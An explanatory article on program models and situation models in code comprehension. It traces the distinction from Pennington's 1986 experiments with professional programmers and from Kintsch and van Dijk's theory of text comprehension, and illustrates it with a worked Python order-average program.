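# Program models and situation models in code comprehension

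## What a program model and a situation model are

Code comprehension is working out, from source code, how a program runs and what it is for. Programmers do it whenever they fix, extend, review or reuse code, often code that someone else wrote. According to *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023), most of the concepts that researchers still use to describe it date from the 1980s. One of these is the distinction between two mental representations that a reader can form of the same program. A program model represents the program's elementary operations and the order in which they run. A situation model represents what the program accomplishes, in terms of the problem it was written to solve.

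The distinction entered the study of programming through Pennington's work at the University of Chicago. In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) took a 15-line program and asked how many different things a person could know about it.

### The order-average program

The program goes through a list of clients and the quantity that each ordered this month. It computes the average order over all clients and the average over only those clients who ordered something, and it prints the second figure. Pennington's listing is in COBOL, a business programming language that resembles English. Here is the same program in Python, with numbers added to the lines:

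```python
records = iter([(101, 12), (102, 0), (103, 6),
                (104, 0), (105, 12), (999999, 0)])

count_clients = 0                                      # 1
total_orders = 0                                       # 2
inactive_clients = 0                                   # 3
client_id, quantity = next(records)                    # 4
while client_id != 999999:                             # 5
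    count_clients += 1                                 # 6
    total_orders += quantity                           # 7
    if quantity == 0:                                  # 8
        inactive_clients += 1                          # 9
    client_id, quantity = next(records)                # 10
active_clients = count_clients - inactive_clients      # 11
client_avg = total_orders / count_clients              # 12
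active_avg = total_orders / active_clients             # 13
print("Average order, ordering clients:", active_avg)  # 14
```

Each record pairs a client's number with a quantity, and `next` fetches one record. The number 999999 marks the end of the list and belongs to no client. The important difference for a reader of the COBOL original is that the body of the loop is at the bottom of the listing, after the print statement, so the lines don't appear in the order they run.

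On this list of five clients the three running figures develop as follows.

| After client | count_clients | total_orders | inactive_clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 (ordered 12) | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 102 (ordered 0) | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 103 (ordered 6) | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| 104 (ordered 0) | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| 105 (ordered 12) | 5 | 30 | 2 |

Line 11 then gives 5 − 2 = 3 active clients. The program prints 10.0, which is the average over the clients who ordered (30 / 3). The average over all clients is 30 / 5 = 6.

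### Four kinds of information in one text

Pennington extracted four descriptions from the listing, each of which brings out some relations between its parts and obscures others.

A goal hierarchy sets out what the program must produce and breaks each product into subgoals. The two averages and the printed line are at the top. The subgoals under the average for ordering clients are counting those clients, summing their orders and dividing. Anyone looking at the hierarchy can tell at once whether the program computes an average, a question like one Pennington asked programmers. But the hierarchy doesn't show the method, so a program that went through the list once to count clients and a second time to sum their orders would have the same hierarchy.

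Data flow is the path by which values pass from inputs to outputs. The quantities go into `total_orders`. The program computes `active_clients` from `count_clients` and `inactive_clients`, and `active_avg` from `active_clients` and `total_orders`. Tracing these paths shows that `count_clients` affects `active_avg`, although the two names never appear on the same line. It also shows some of the order in which lines must run, since line 13 needs a value that line 11 produces. But the reader must already know what an average is to see that the sum, count and division belong together.

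Control flow is the order in which statements execute. Lines 1 to 4 run once, the loop repeats for every client, and lines 11 to 14 run once at the end. Another of Pennington's questions was whether the program counts the last record in the file as a client. A reader who follows the sequence can easily see that it does not, because line 10 reads the end marker, line 5 tests it, and the loop stops before line 6 adds one to the count. But the same reader has to find `inactive_clients` in lines 3, 9 and 11 to learn what happens to it, and the sequence doesn't show that the zero in line 2 is there for the division in line 13.

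Pennington's remaining description pairs conditions with actions. If the record is the end marker, the loop ends; if it is a client with a quantity of zero, `inactive_clients` grows by one. A reader can use a table of such pairs to find the result of a condition or the conditions that could have caused a result. The table also shows what must be true at a given moment, for instance that `client_id` equals 999999 whenever line 11 starts. Someone who thinks in these terms is likely to ask what happens if nobody ordered anything this month, in which case line 13 divides by zero and the program crashes. Sequence and purpose are hard to recover from the table.

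Recipes can also be understood in several ways. Pennington's example is spaghetti carbonara. A cook can think of the dish as a set of things to make, a sequence of steps, a set of cues for when to act, or the path of the cheese, half of which goes to the table and half into the egg mixture. No single way of writing the recipe makes all four equally clear.

The four descriptions come from computer scientists' formal analyses of programs, and Pennington offers them as features of the text that a reader may or may not detect. The program model and the situation model, by contrast, are hypotheses about what a reader actually takes from the text.

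### The two models, and readers who hold only one

A program model contains the elementary operations, roughly what each line does, and the control flow that connects them. A situation model contains the program's function, or goals, expressed in terms of the problem domain, such as clients, orders and months without a sale. Pennington took the idea of a situation model from research on reading, which distinguishes what is written in a text from the situation it describes. Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck explain in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* that the two models are separated because operations and control flow are explicit in the program text, while the reader has to infer the main goals with the help of domain knowledge.

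Suppose a reader has only a program model. She can run the code by hand, so she knows that `total_orders` is 18 after the third record and why the end marker adds nothing to the count. She could work out both even if every variable had a single-letter name. But she doesn't know what a record stands for. The sales office then changes the file so that each record holds one order instead of one client's monthly total, and client 101's 12 units now appear as two orders of 6. She confirms that the loop can handle a longer list and leaves the code unchanged. The program now prints 30 / 4 = 7.5, but the correct average per client is still 10, because the same three clients ordered the 30 units.

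A colleague has only a situation model. He knows that the printed figure is the average order among clients who ordered, and he can predict without looking at the code that a sixth client with no order would leave it at 10. His manager asks him to drop the average over all clients. He reasons that clients without an order no longer matter, so he makes the loop skip them by putting `if quantity == 0: continue` above line 6. He is right about the clients, but `continue` jumps back to line 5 without running line 10, the only line in the loop that fetches another record. When the program reaches client 102, it tests that same record forever.

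Both readers are exaggerated, but milder versions exist. *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) describes professionals with poor comprehension scores who thought aloud while they studied a longer program. Some followed the listing in great detail but rarely asked why an action was necessary. Others jumped to a conclusion about the program's purpose from a variable name or a single action, and a few of these ended up with "rather fanciful stories about what was going on". All of them were experienced, so one-sided understanding isn't limited to beginners.

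### Why data flow is hard to place

Control flow belongs in the program model and function in the situation model. Data flow could belong in either. Even if every name in the program were a single letter, so that line 11 read `d = a - c`, a careful reader could still trace which values affect which without knowing anything about clients or orders. Data flow therefore seems to belong in the program model.

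Later authors nevertheless group data flow with function. Burkhardt and colleagues argue that data flow represents the changes a program makes to the situation in the world, and that a program reaches its goals by modifying data. They grant that data flow is explicit in the text, but add that a program's structure does not highlight it the way it highlights control flow, so readers may find it hard to extract. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck, in *An Empirical Study of Novice Program Comprehension in the Imperative and Object-Oriented Styles*, are more tentative, writing that data flow "may be considered" part of the higher-level model because the changes that carry data from input to output are so closely related to the program's goals.

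Pennington's own reports contain an argument that is probably better. Much of the order of statements in a program is arbitrary, but its data flow is not. Swapping lines 1 and 2 changes the control flow, but every value still goes where it did before and the program still does the same job. Someone who works backwards from the final outputs along the data flow can also recover a good part of the goal hierarchy.

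Following data flow is therefore a good way to work out a program's purpose, but a person may trace the values without working out what they are for. An experimenter who counts correct answers about data flow as evidence of a situation model may credit people with an understanding of clients and orders that they don't have.

### Names for the models and for ways of reading

Authors use different names for the two models. In the longer of the two 1986 reports, Pennington contrasts the situation model with a "textbase", reading research's term for a representation of what a text says. In the other, Pennington also describes a "program world", where instructions act on data, and a "domain world" of real objects that are the reason for the program. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck use "program model" and "domain model", as does Détienne in *What model(s) for program understanding?*, with "textbase"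 and "mental model" as alternatives. Burkhardt and colleagues prefer "program model" and "situation model". These later authors all trace the distinction to Pennington's 1987 publications and treat a domain model and a situation model as the same thing.

In the 1990s von Mayrhauser and Vans combined earlier theories into an integrated metamodel, in which readers switch between three levels of understanding and draw on a shared store of knowledge. Descriptions of the metamodel sometimes call one of these levels the "domain model" and another the "situation model", which can cause confusion.

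Four more terms describe how a reader builds either model. Bottom-up comprehension means reading individual statements first and combining them into larger units until their purpose is clear. A reader might see some zeros, then a loop, then some arithmetic, and eventually recognize an average. Top-down comprehension means starting with a hypothesis about the code's purpose, such as that it produces a monthly sales report, and searching the code for evidence of it. A programming plan is a stereotyped pattern of code that achieves a common goal. For example, lines 2 and 7 together keep a running total, even though line 2 is before the loop and line 7 is inside it. A beacon is a feature of the code that signals a familiar operation, such as a total divided by a count, which signals an average.

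### What researchers dispute

Pennington's experiments suggested that readers build the program model first, while advocates of top-down comprehension expect readers to guess a program's purpose before they take in most of the detail.

Whether a reader needs both models presumably depends on the job. The mistakes that the two imagined readers made with the order program suggest that both are needed, and Pennington's best readers checked one kind of understanding against the other. But a programmer who only has to correct the wording in line 14 needs very little of either.

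The trouble with data flow is one reason to doubt that a test can tell the two models apart. Wyrich gives a broader reason. Few studies compare common ways of measuring code comprehension, and most of those that do find that the measures do not correlate with each other.

Laboratory results may not carry over to working software because of its size. *Comprehension of 'Large' Programs in the Context of a Program Maintenance Task* (1987) states that careful line-by-line reading suits a program of 20 lines but is impossible for one of a million.

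## How theories of reading gave rise to the distinction

Pennington borrowed the two models from psychologists who studied how people read prose. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) described how readers connect the statements in a text and reduce them to a gist. The theory covered only the text itself until 1983, when Kintsch and van Dijk extended it to include the situation that the text describes.

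### How a reader connects a text

The basic unit of the 1978 model is the proposition, which consists of a predicate and one or more arguments. A predicate is typically a verb, an adjective or a connective, and its arguments are concepts or other propositions. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, discuss a text of only two sentences: "The turtle sat on a log. A fish swam under the log." In the 1978 notation it breaks down roughly into four propositions:

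1. (SIT, TURTLE)
2. (LOCATION: ON, 1, LOG)
3. (SWIM, FISH)
4. (LOCATION: UNDER, 3, LOG)

The "1" inside proposition 2 stands for the whole of proposition 1, since the log is where the sitting happens.

The reader links two propositions when they share an argument or when one contains the other. Proposition 1 is part of 2, 3 is part of 4, and 2 and 4 share the log, so all four belong to one network, called the microstructure. If the second sentence had been "A fish swam in the pond", nothing would connect it to the first, and the reader would have to infer that the log was in the pond.

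Nobody can hold a long text in mind at once, so the reader in this model works in chunks and carries a few propositions from each chunk to the next. Kintsch and van Dijk illustrate this with the opening paragraph of a research report about students in the Black Panther Party who all had the party's signs on their bumpers and complained about getting too many traffic tickets. The simulated reader works through the paragraph's 46 propositions one sentence at a time and carries over four each time, preferring recent ones and those near the top of the network. This works until the last sentence, where "we" and "their charges" refer to nothing among the four. The reader then has to search further back, which takes effort, whereas the ordinary check for shared arguments is automatic.

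A reader is more likely to recall a proposition that goes through more cycles. If the chance of recalling it is p after one cycle, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k after k cycles. The proposition that police and Panthers had clashed goes through all five cycles. With p = 0.1, a value from one of the simulations, a reader has a 41% chance of recalling it, compared with 10% for a detail that goes through one cycle.

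Readers also reduce the network to a gist, the macrostructure. They drop propositions that nothing later depends on, replace several particular propositions with a general one, or replace a series of actions with the event they make up (paying, for example, is part of eating in a restaurant). The reader's goals determine what counts as relevant. A reader who takes the paragraph as the start of a research report reduces it to the idea that bumper stickers led to tickets, and finally to the fact that someone did an experiment. The microstructure and macrostructure together make up the textbase.

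Kintsch and van Dijk asked people to recall the whole report, and some of what people wrote wasn't in it. Immediately after reading, 72% of the propositions in their accounts reproduced the report. Among people tested three months later, 48% did, and the share of plausible additions was almost twice as large. About 1% of the propositions were errors. In the 1978 model, the plausible additions are reconstructions, which people make when they can no longer retrieve the original.

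### What van Dijk and Kintsch added in 1983

Readers go beyond the text even while it is in front of them, so memory loss can't be the whole explanation. The four propositions about the log form a complete textbase, but none of them connects the turtle with the fish. Readers still conclude immediately that the turtle was above the fish. They could reach this conclusion by applying a rule about "above" and "under", but Kintsch and Rawson think that most people don't need to, because they know about turtles, logs and water and can put the scene together.

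In their 1983 book *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension*, van Dijk and Kintsch proposed that a reader represents a text's wording, its propositions (the textbase) and also the situation it describes (the situation model). Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986), in *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, compare the addition of the situation model to the distinction between meaning and reference in philosophy and linguistics. A person can form a situation model without a text, by exploring and trying things out, while a textbase always belongs to a particular text.

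A reader with only a textbase has a limited understanding of what the text describes. Kintsch and Rawson give the example of a passage about heart valves. A reader with a correct textbase can recite the passage and knows that it is about valves, but to work out how the heart functions, the reader has to remember where its chambers are and add the valves to that layout.

In a classic experiment, Bransford, Barclay and Franks (*Sentence memory*, 1972) tested whether people could recognize sentences they had heard earlier. In one sentence, turtles rested on a log and a fish swam beneath them. The test included a new version in which the fish swam beneath the log, which describes the same scene. In a comparison sentence, the turtles rested beside the log, so the same change of wording produced a different scene. People who remember only wording or propositions should notice the change equally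 well in both cases, while people who remember the scene should tend to miss it when the turtles are on the log. The experiment is famous for showing the second pattern. However, Rachev's 2025 Bulgarian replication didn't find the significant interaction that Bransford and colleagues had reported. The replication's outcome is recorded as uninformative, so it doesn't refute the original, but memory for the scenes in single sentences is a weak basis for the distinction on its own.

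### Three kinds of memory for a programmer's manual

Schmalhofer and Glavanov ran a fuller test, using the kind of text people read in order to do something. They wrote a 742-word introduction to data in the programming language LISP, based on the opening pages of a real manual. Each of their three experiments had 64 participants, all undergraduates who knew nothing about LISP. Half expected to write a summary afterwards, and the rest expected a programming task in which they would write and check LISP expressions.

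In the first experiment, the participants read the manual one sentence at a time, at their own pace. The prospective summarizers took 407 seconds on average and the prospective programmers 326. The two groups also divided their time differently. The summarizers spent the most time per word on the introduction, outline and closing summary, while the programmers spent the most on the paragraphs that introduced LISP's basic concepts.

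In the second experiment, everyone studied the manual for nine minutes and then judged whether each test sentence had appeared in it word for word. The sentences came in four forms.

| Form | Example | What still agrees with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PSY100 is a legal atom, that concludes with a number. | Wording, meaning and the rules of LISP |
| Paraphrase | PSY100 is a legal atom, which ends with a numeral. | Meaning and rules |
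| Changed meaning | PSY100 is a legal atom, which begins with a letter. | Rules only |
| Changed correctness | PSY.100 is a legal atom, that contains a dot. | None of these |

Someone who accepts original sentences more often than paraphrases remembers the wording, and someone who accepts paraphrases more often than sentences with changed meanings remembers the propositions. Someone who accepts new sentences that are true of LISP more often than false ones is presumably relying on a model of LISP itself. The measure of each kind of memory, d′, is zero when a person can't tell the two kinds of sentence apart and rises as the person distinguishes them better.

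| Reading goal | Wording | Propositions | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | −0.10 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Use LISP | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

The prospective programmers remembered the situation better and the propositions worse, as the theory implies. Unexpectedly, they also remembered the wording better. Schmalhofer and Glavanov suspected that some sentences were still in short-term memory, so in the third experiment participants spent about 15 minutes on an unrelated text before the test.

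Memory for wording then almost disappeared. The groups no longer differed reliably in their memory for propositions, and the programmers' advantage in memory for the situation was mainly higher accuracy after several seconds. When the researchers pooled the last two experiments, the reading goal had only a marginally significant effect on the kind of memory.

The evidence for the situation model itself was much stronger. Eleven seconds after a sentence appeared, the summarizers accepted 43% of new sentences that were true of LISP and 15% of false ones, while the programmers accepted 55% and 11%. Both groups also retrieved information about the situation faster than information about propositions.

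These results don't prove that readers store two separate representations. They might store only propositions and work out at the test whether a new sentence is plausible. Schmalhofer and Glavanov reply that the prospective programmers should then have remembered propositions about the details of LISP better, because they had concentrated on those details. In the second experiment they remembered them worse, but the difference wasn't reliable in the third, which weakens the reply. The false sentences also altered the LISP example, turning PSY100 into PSY.100, so some participants may have rejected an unfamiliar string without consulting any model of LISP, although the researchers chose alterations that are hard to notice.

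### The claims that program researchers inherited

Researchers studying program comprehension took from this work the claims that readers build the textbase more or less automatically and that the situation model is optional, depending on readers' domain knowledge and effort. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck give both claims in their account of the reading research. In *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck apply them to code, with the program model in place of the textbase. They add that a situation model takes time to build and depends on the task.

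The reading research supports a weaker version. Kintsch and van Dijk regard comprehension as automatic only while new propositions connect with those the reader still holds in mind. Searching memory and inferring a missing link take effort, and the gist depends on the reader's goals. But some inferences about the situation take almost no effort. Anyone who reads that Fred parked the car and locked the door assumes the door is the car's. Kintsch and Rawson, who give this example, think that relevant knowledge comes to mind automatically in a familiar domain but may take conscious effort to recall in an unfamiliar one.

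The LISP study also fits poorly with the claim that situation models are optional. The summarizers did not need to learn LISP, but they remembered the situation at least as well as the propositions. A programmer who has spent ten years in a sales office may think of the order-average program's purpose as easily as the order of its lines.

### How far a program resembles prose

Treating code as text helps explain some of what programmers do. Détienne compares documenting a program with summarizing a text, and cites a study in which experts documenting someone else's code wrote nearly twice as many comments on particular instructions as on the wider task. Détienne takes this as a sign that they had built a textbase. That may be right, but people write comments for other readers, and the experts may have left out what they considered obvious.

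Atwood and Ramsey in 1978, and Vessey in 1989, applied the theory more literally. They treated a program as a hierarchy of propositions in which a statement inside a loop sits one level below the loop. Readers of prose recall high-level propositions best, so a fault should be harder to find the deeper it lies in the hierarchy. According to Détienne, the data gave this idea little support.

One difficulty in applying the theory to programs is that they run. To learn that `total_orders` is 18 after the third record, a reader has to execute the loop mentally. This goes beyond the text but requires no knowledge of clients, so what the reader learns doesn't fit well into either half of the theory. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck point out that Pennington assigned knowledge of a program's state at a given moment to neither model.

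Prose and code also differ in order. In Kintsch and van Dijk's model, the reader goes through a text from left to right. Code runs in the order of its lines only until it reaches a loop, a branch or a call to another routine. In Pennington's COBOL listing, the print statement comes before the body of the loop, so a reader going down the page sees the result before the calculation. Novelists can also tell events out of order, but their readers rarely have to work out the exact sequence.

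The connections between statements in code don't match those in text either. In the 1978 model, shared arguments connect the parts of a text. The nearest equivalent in code is a shared variable, such as `quantity` in lines 7 and 8 of the order-average program, and following shared variables is close to following data flow. The analogy would therefore put data flow in the program model, but program researchers usually put it in the situation model.

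Programs also have exact semantics. Kintsch and van Dijk observe that neither a text nor a person's understanding of it is completely unambiguous, and writers rely on readers to fill gaps, which a computer doesn't do. A reader may assume that a loop moves on to the next record, but the program does so only if it reaches line 10. These semantics define only what the code does, so a reader can still misunderstand whether `quantity` means one order or a month's total, just as they could in prose.

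Burkhardt and colleagues argue that Pennington's program model has no counterpart to the macrostructure, or gist, of a long text, because it has no place for larger units of code. They extend the model with routines, the named blocks into which programmers divide code. The steps towards one goal may still be scattered over several routines.

### Whether function is the main idea

In Kintsch's theory, the main idea of a text determines how the reader's network of propositions is organized. Programming researchers have generally taken a program's main idea to be its function. In *Structural knowledge and language notational properties in program comprehension*, Romero and du Boulay instead propose that programmers organize their knowledge in several ways at once, and that which way matters most depends partly on the programming language. Most earlier studies used procedural languages, in which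 a program is a series of steps. When Romero and du Boulay studied programmers who used Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules, they found that the structure of the data mattered more than function.

An earlier study by Beganz and Hassell supports the same conclusion. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck report that its Prolog experts, while thinking aloud about a small program, concentrated first on data structures and later on function. This finding is compatible with the distinction between how a program runs and what it accomplishes, but it means that a reader who is slow to answer questions about function may have a well-organized understanding of something else.

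### Reading or problem solving

Koenemann, Robertson and others reject the comparison with reading altogether and regard program comprehension as problem solving. They argue in part that programmers choose what to read and in what order. Détienne cites a 1990 study by Robertson and colleagues in which 11% of experienced programmers' reading activity involved a change of direction, and 17% of their searching went backwards through the code. The programmers took longer when they changed direction, which the researchers interpreted as time spent making decisions, though the programmers may also have been looking for their place.

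Détienne replies that these critics have a simplistic view of reading theories. A theory with a situation model already allows for inference, selective attention and strategies that vary with the task, as they did for the two groups of LISP readers. This fairly answers the claim that text theories can't accommodate readers who jump around in the code. But observing any one reading pattern is weaker evidence for the theory if it allows many others.

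Kintsch's position is narrower than Détienne's. Kintsch and Rawson compare normal reading to perception and contrast it with deliberate problem solving, which skilled readers need only when understanding breaks down. A programmer tracing an unfamiliar loop may need such problem solving much of the time.

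## The bottom-up view that readers grasp control flow first

On the bottom-up view, readers join statements into larger units and understand a program's purpose last. The best evidence comes from two experiments Pennington ran with professional programmers between 1983 and 1985. She concluded that these units follow the program's control flow.

### Chunking

Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, gave an early account of how readers join statements. They distinguished syntactic knowledge of one language, such as where the semicolons go, from semantic knowledge that applies in many languages, such as how to swap two values or sort a list. Programmers learn syntax by rote and forget it easily. While reading, they use it to build a representation of the code's meaning, at levels from single statements to the purpose of the whole program.

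People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, so nobody can take in a program character by character. Shneiderman and Mayer propose that a reader recognizes what a group of statements does, remembers the group as a single item, or chunk, and combines chunks into larger ones until one chunk covers the whole program. In the order-average program, a reader might turn lines 6 to 10 into "deal with one client" and then add line 5 to get "go through all the clients". Chunking should be easiest in code without arbitrary jumps, where the reader can tell what a group does without looking elsewhere. Shneiderman and Mayer also think a reader can understand the details without seeing the overall pattern, or know what a program does without fully understanding its details.

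Part of their evidence was a memory test. Seventy-nine people, from nonprogrammers to experienced professionals, tried to memorize two FORTRAN programs of about 20 statements each, one in its proper order and the other shuffled. The nonprogrammers did about equally badly on both, while the professionals did badly on the shuffled program but very well on the intact one. Experienced programmers had evidently remembered something more abstract than the lines, because their mistakes, such as renaming a variable consistently throughout, tended to preserve the program's meaning.

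This doesn't show what holds a chunk together. Statements might stick together in memory because they run one after the other or because they serve the same goal. A result in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* (McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues, 1981) is ambiguous in the same way. They showed people a 31-line program five times and asked them to write it down after each look. On the last attempt, all the experts but very few beginners recalled the two lines that open a pair of nested loops. The experts may have remembered the loops as units of control flow, but Pennington points out that these lines could also have reminded them of a familiar plan. Also, only three experts saw the program in its proper order.

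### Two hypotheses about the same statements

Pennington therefore compared two hypotheses. The text-structure hypothesis is that readers organize a program by a few abstract patterns of control flow: a sequence of statements, a loop, or a choice between alternatives. Keywords such as `while` and `if` help them find where these units begin and end, and small units combine into larger ones. At first readers label the units only roughly. In the order-average program, they see that lines 1 to 4 initialize some variables, lines 5 to 10 read records in a loop, and lines 11 to 14 calculate and print something. They take longer to work out the program's purpose because the code that serves it is spread across units. The average for ordering clients, for example, depends on line 2 in the opening sequence, line 7 in the loop and line 13 in the calculation.

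According to the plan hypothesis, experts know hundreds or even thousands of programming plans, such as counting, searching or keeping a running total. They recognize a plan from a few of its parts, then look for the other parts or assume they are there. Readers who work this way would understand function and data flow early and know less about the exact order of the steps. Advocates of plans had argued that experts read this way, and their experiments are part of the case for top-down comprehension.

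The hypotheses lead to opposite predictions about which statements are close together in a reader's memory. Pennington's example uses three statements from the order-average program, which in the Python version are:

- line 2, `total_orders = 0`
- line 4, `client_id, quantity = next(records)`
- line 7, `total_orders += quantity`

If control flow organizes the reader's memory, line 2 should be closer to line 4 than to line 7, because lines 2 and 4 both belong to the sequence that runs once before the loop. If plans organize it, line 2 should be closer to line 7, because those two lines together keep the running total.

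Researchers can test this with priming. People usually recognize an item faster right after seeing one that is close to it in memory. An experimenter can therefore show line 2 after line 4 to some programmers and after line 7 to others, and compare how long they take to confirm that line 2 was in the program.

Earlier studies had produced some evidence that control flow matters. Pennington cites a 1983 study by Norcio and Kerst in which programmers tended to switch between correct and incorrect recall at the boundaries of control-flow units. In a dissertation that year, Schmidt found that programmers studied code longer at these boundaries. Pennington still expected function and data flow to dominate, so she is less likely to have designed her experiments, even unintentionally, to favor the result she got.

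### Eighty programmers and eight short programs

Pennington recruited 80 professional programmers from a pool of more than 400 volunteers. Forty worked mainly in COBOL and 40 in FORTRAN, and on average they had about ten years of experience. She took eight segments from four full-length programs in use at computer installations in the Chicago area, and adapted each so that it was exactly 15 lines long and did something sensible on its own. The order-average program was one of the eight, and she describes it as unusually simple.

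The programmers studied each segment for three periods of 90 seconds. After each period they answered yes-or-no questions about the segment. After the first two periods they also typed in as much of the code as they could remember, and after the third they took the priming test. Their instructions were to concentrate on understanding the code, not memorizing it.

Each programmer saw 22 statements, one at a time, and decided as quickly as possible whether each was in the segment. Seven were false and combined real variable names in operations that the segment didn't contain. Among the true statements, some targets followed a statement from the same control-flow unit and others followed one from the same plan. One line might make another easier to remember just because the two are close together or share a variable, so Pennington balanced these and other similarities across all the pairs.

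Programmers recognized a target 105 milliseconds faster on average after a statement from the same control-flow unit than after one from the same plan. Recognition took about two and a half seconds, so the difference was around 4%. The advantage was 137 ms in FORTRAN and 73 ms in COBOL. Among programmers who scored in the top quarter on the questions, the advantage was 237 ms.

The 105 ms difference was significant when tested across programmers (p < .04), which suggests that it would hold for other programmers. The evidence that it would hold for other statements is slightly weaker. Tested across statements, it narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold (p < .06), as did the larger difference among the best readers. The choice of statements clearly mattered, since Pennington had divided the targets arbitrarily into two sets and the averages she gives imply that one set took about 260 ms longer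 than the other, more than twice the priming effect. Her design compensates for this, because each set followed control-flow partners for half of the programmers and plan partners for the other half. But with effects this uneven, another selection of statements might have produced a weaker result.

Some targets also appeared twice in a test, once after each kind of partner, so Pennington could compare the same person's times for the same statement. Responses were again faster after a control-flow partner, but the times varied too much for the difference to be reliable. By itself, the priming test is decent evidence against the idea that plans organize an expert's memory, and somewhat weaker evidence that control flow does.

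### Which questions the programmers got wrong

Pennington also used the 48 comprehension questions, six for each segment, to test the hypotheses. The plan hypothesis implies that readers should find questions about function and data flow easiest, while the text-structure hypothesis implies that questions about single operations and control flow should be easiest. The examples below are versions of Pennington's questions about the order-average program, with error rates averaged over all eight segments.

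| Kind of question | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Does `total_orders` start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow | Does the program count the last record as a client? | 21% |
| Data flow | Does `count_clients` affect `active_avg`? | 28% |
| State | Does `client_id` have a known value at the end? | 30% |
| Function | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

The text-structure hypothesis implies this order, and the differences between kinds of question were also significant with questions as the unit of analysis. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the 34% error rate on function questions means that many of these professionals had only a weak understanding of what 15 lines of code were for.

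The errors on function came mainly from the COBOL programmers. The FORTRAN programmers did better on function than on data flow or state, so the steady rise in the table partly comes from averaging two different patterns. Pennington considered whether the two groups had different backgrounds, but sex, education and college major were unrelated to comprehension scores. She then compared the best and worst quarters of the programmers within each language. The worst readers had trouble with function, as was typical of the COBOL group, while the best readers' errors looked more like those of the FORTRAN group.

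Pennington took this to mean that readers grasp function late, and that FORTRAN readers had more often reached that stage than COBOL readers before their four and a half minutes ran out. COBOL's layout could be one reason, because its readers may have to put the lines in the order they run before they can see the program's purpose. She calls this explanation tentative because the languages and the people who used them also differed in other ways. The difference between strong and weak readers was only marginally reliable.

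The inference that readers grasp function late also depends on comparing different people, because nobody followed a single reader from the first period of study to the third. Pennington asked questions at intervals and could in principle have compared early answers with later ones, but there were too few answers at each point for the comparison to be informative. Study 1 therefore supports "control flow is easier" more directly than "control flow comes first".

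Response times fit the bottom-up view less well. Correct answers about operations were fastest, followed by those about control flow, as expected. But correct answers about function were slightly faster than those about data flow, after Pennington adjusted for question length. If readers had to assemble a program's purpose from its parts each time they were asked about it, answers about function should have been slow. Pennington interprets this to mean that readers who had already stored the purpose could retrieve it fairly quickly, while the others found it hard to work out on the spot. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that some readers recognized the purpose early.

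Her strongest reply comes from the best readers, who showed the largest priming effect for control flow even though they made far fewer errors on function. A memory organized by control flow therefore isn't just a sign that the reader hasn't yet understood what the program is for.

Even so, the experiment can't establish that this organization is natural. COBOL and FORTRAN programs are series of steps, and professionals learn to write them that way. Pennington remarks that if function had dominated, she could have made a good case that it was the natural form, because language and training both favor procedure. Her result could reflect the way people think, the languages they use, or both. Research by Smith and Spoehr on instructions for operating devices suggested that people remember procedures as procedures even when the text has a different form. But in Pennington's data, FORTRAN readers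 did better on control flow and COBOL readers on data flow, which suggests that the language matters.

### A longer program about cables

Programmers at work rarely have to read 15 lines of code without context and then take a memory test. For Study 2, Pennington invited back 40 of the 80 programmers, 20 for each language, from the top and bottom quarters in Study 1. They worked on a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to design industrial plants. The program tracked the space allocated to cables in a building and the cables assigned to that space. Short comments at the top explained this, so the readers had some idea of the program's purpose from the start.

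The programmers heard that a colleague was about to go on vacation and had left them an urgent modification, which he would explain in 45 minutes. Until then they could study the program on a screen, jump around in it and take notes. Half of them thought aloud as they worked. The programmers then wrote a summary of the program and answered 20 questions without looking at the code. After that they learned that the program had to produce an additional output file and a list of exceptions. They had 30 minutes to make the modification, then wrote another summary and answered another 20 questions.

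After the 45 minutes of study, the pattern of errors resembled that in Study 1. The programmers made the fewest errors on control flow, slightly more on data flow, and more still on function and state. Strong and weak readers differed in how many errors they made but not reliably in this pattern. The longer program and the comments at the top did not make function the category with the fewest errors.

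Pennington classified every statement in the first set of summaries. Most (57%) were procedural, meaning they described steps, their order or the conditions for an action. Another 30% concerned data flow or the structure of the data, and 13% concerned function. One programmer described how the program reads a cable record, looks for a match in a table and, if it finds one, reads another file. Another wrote that the program computes the area of the cable accesses in a building.

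She also classified the same statements by level of detail. Of these, 38% referred to files and blocks of the program, 18% to individual operations and variables, and 23% to real objects such as cables and buildings. The remaining 21% were too vague to refer to anything in particular, such as a remark that the program reads and writes a lot of files. Most statements about function referred to cables, space and buildings, while most procedural statements referred to files, searches and computations.

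The summaries are weaker evidence than the results from the questions. A programmer may list a program's steps because colleagues usually want to know them, even if he also understands its purpose. But the summaries agree with those results, and people wrote them in their own words.

After the modification, the pattern reversed. The programmers now made the fewest errors on data flow and function and more on control flow. The reversal was larger among those who thought aloud, although their overall accuracy was about the same as the silent group's. Pennington concluded that the task, and not just the extra time, had changed how they understood the program. This is plausible, since both groups had equal time. But talking can't be the whole cause, because the same people had already thought aloud for 45 minutes before the first set of questions, and their pattern of errors then was no different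 from the silent group's. Talking seems to have made a difference only once they had a change to make.

The comparison may be flawed, because Pennington wrote two matching lists of questions and everyone appears to have answered the same list first. If the second list had slightly easier function questions or harder control-flow questions, the lists would account for part of the reversal. This wouldn't explain why the reversal was larger for people who thought aloud, so some of it is probably real.

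The programmers did surprisingly badly. After the study period, the stronger group made about 40% errors and the weaker group about 60%. Pennington used the programmers' explanations of their answers to correct these figures for guessing. Without the correction, the stronger group made 25% errors and the weaker group at least 30%. Error rates were still high at the end of the session, after an hour and a quarter of studying and modifying the program.

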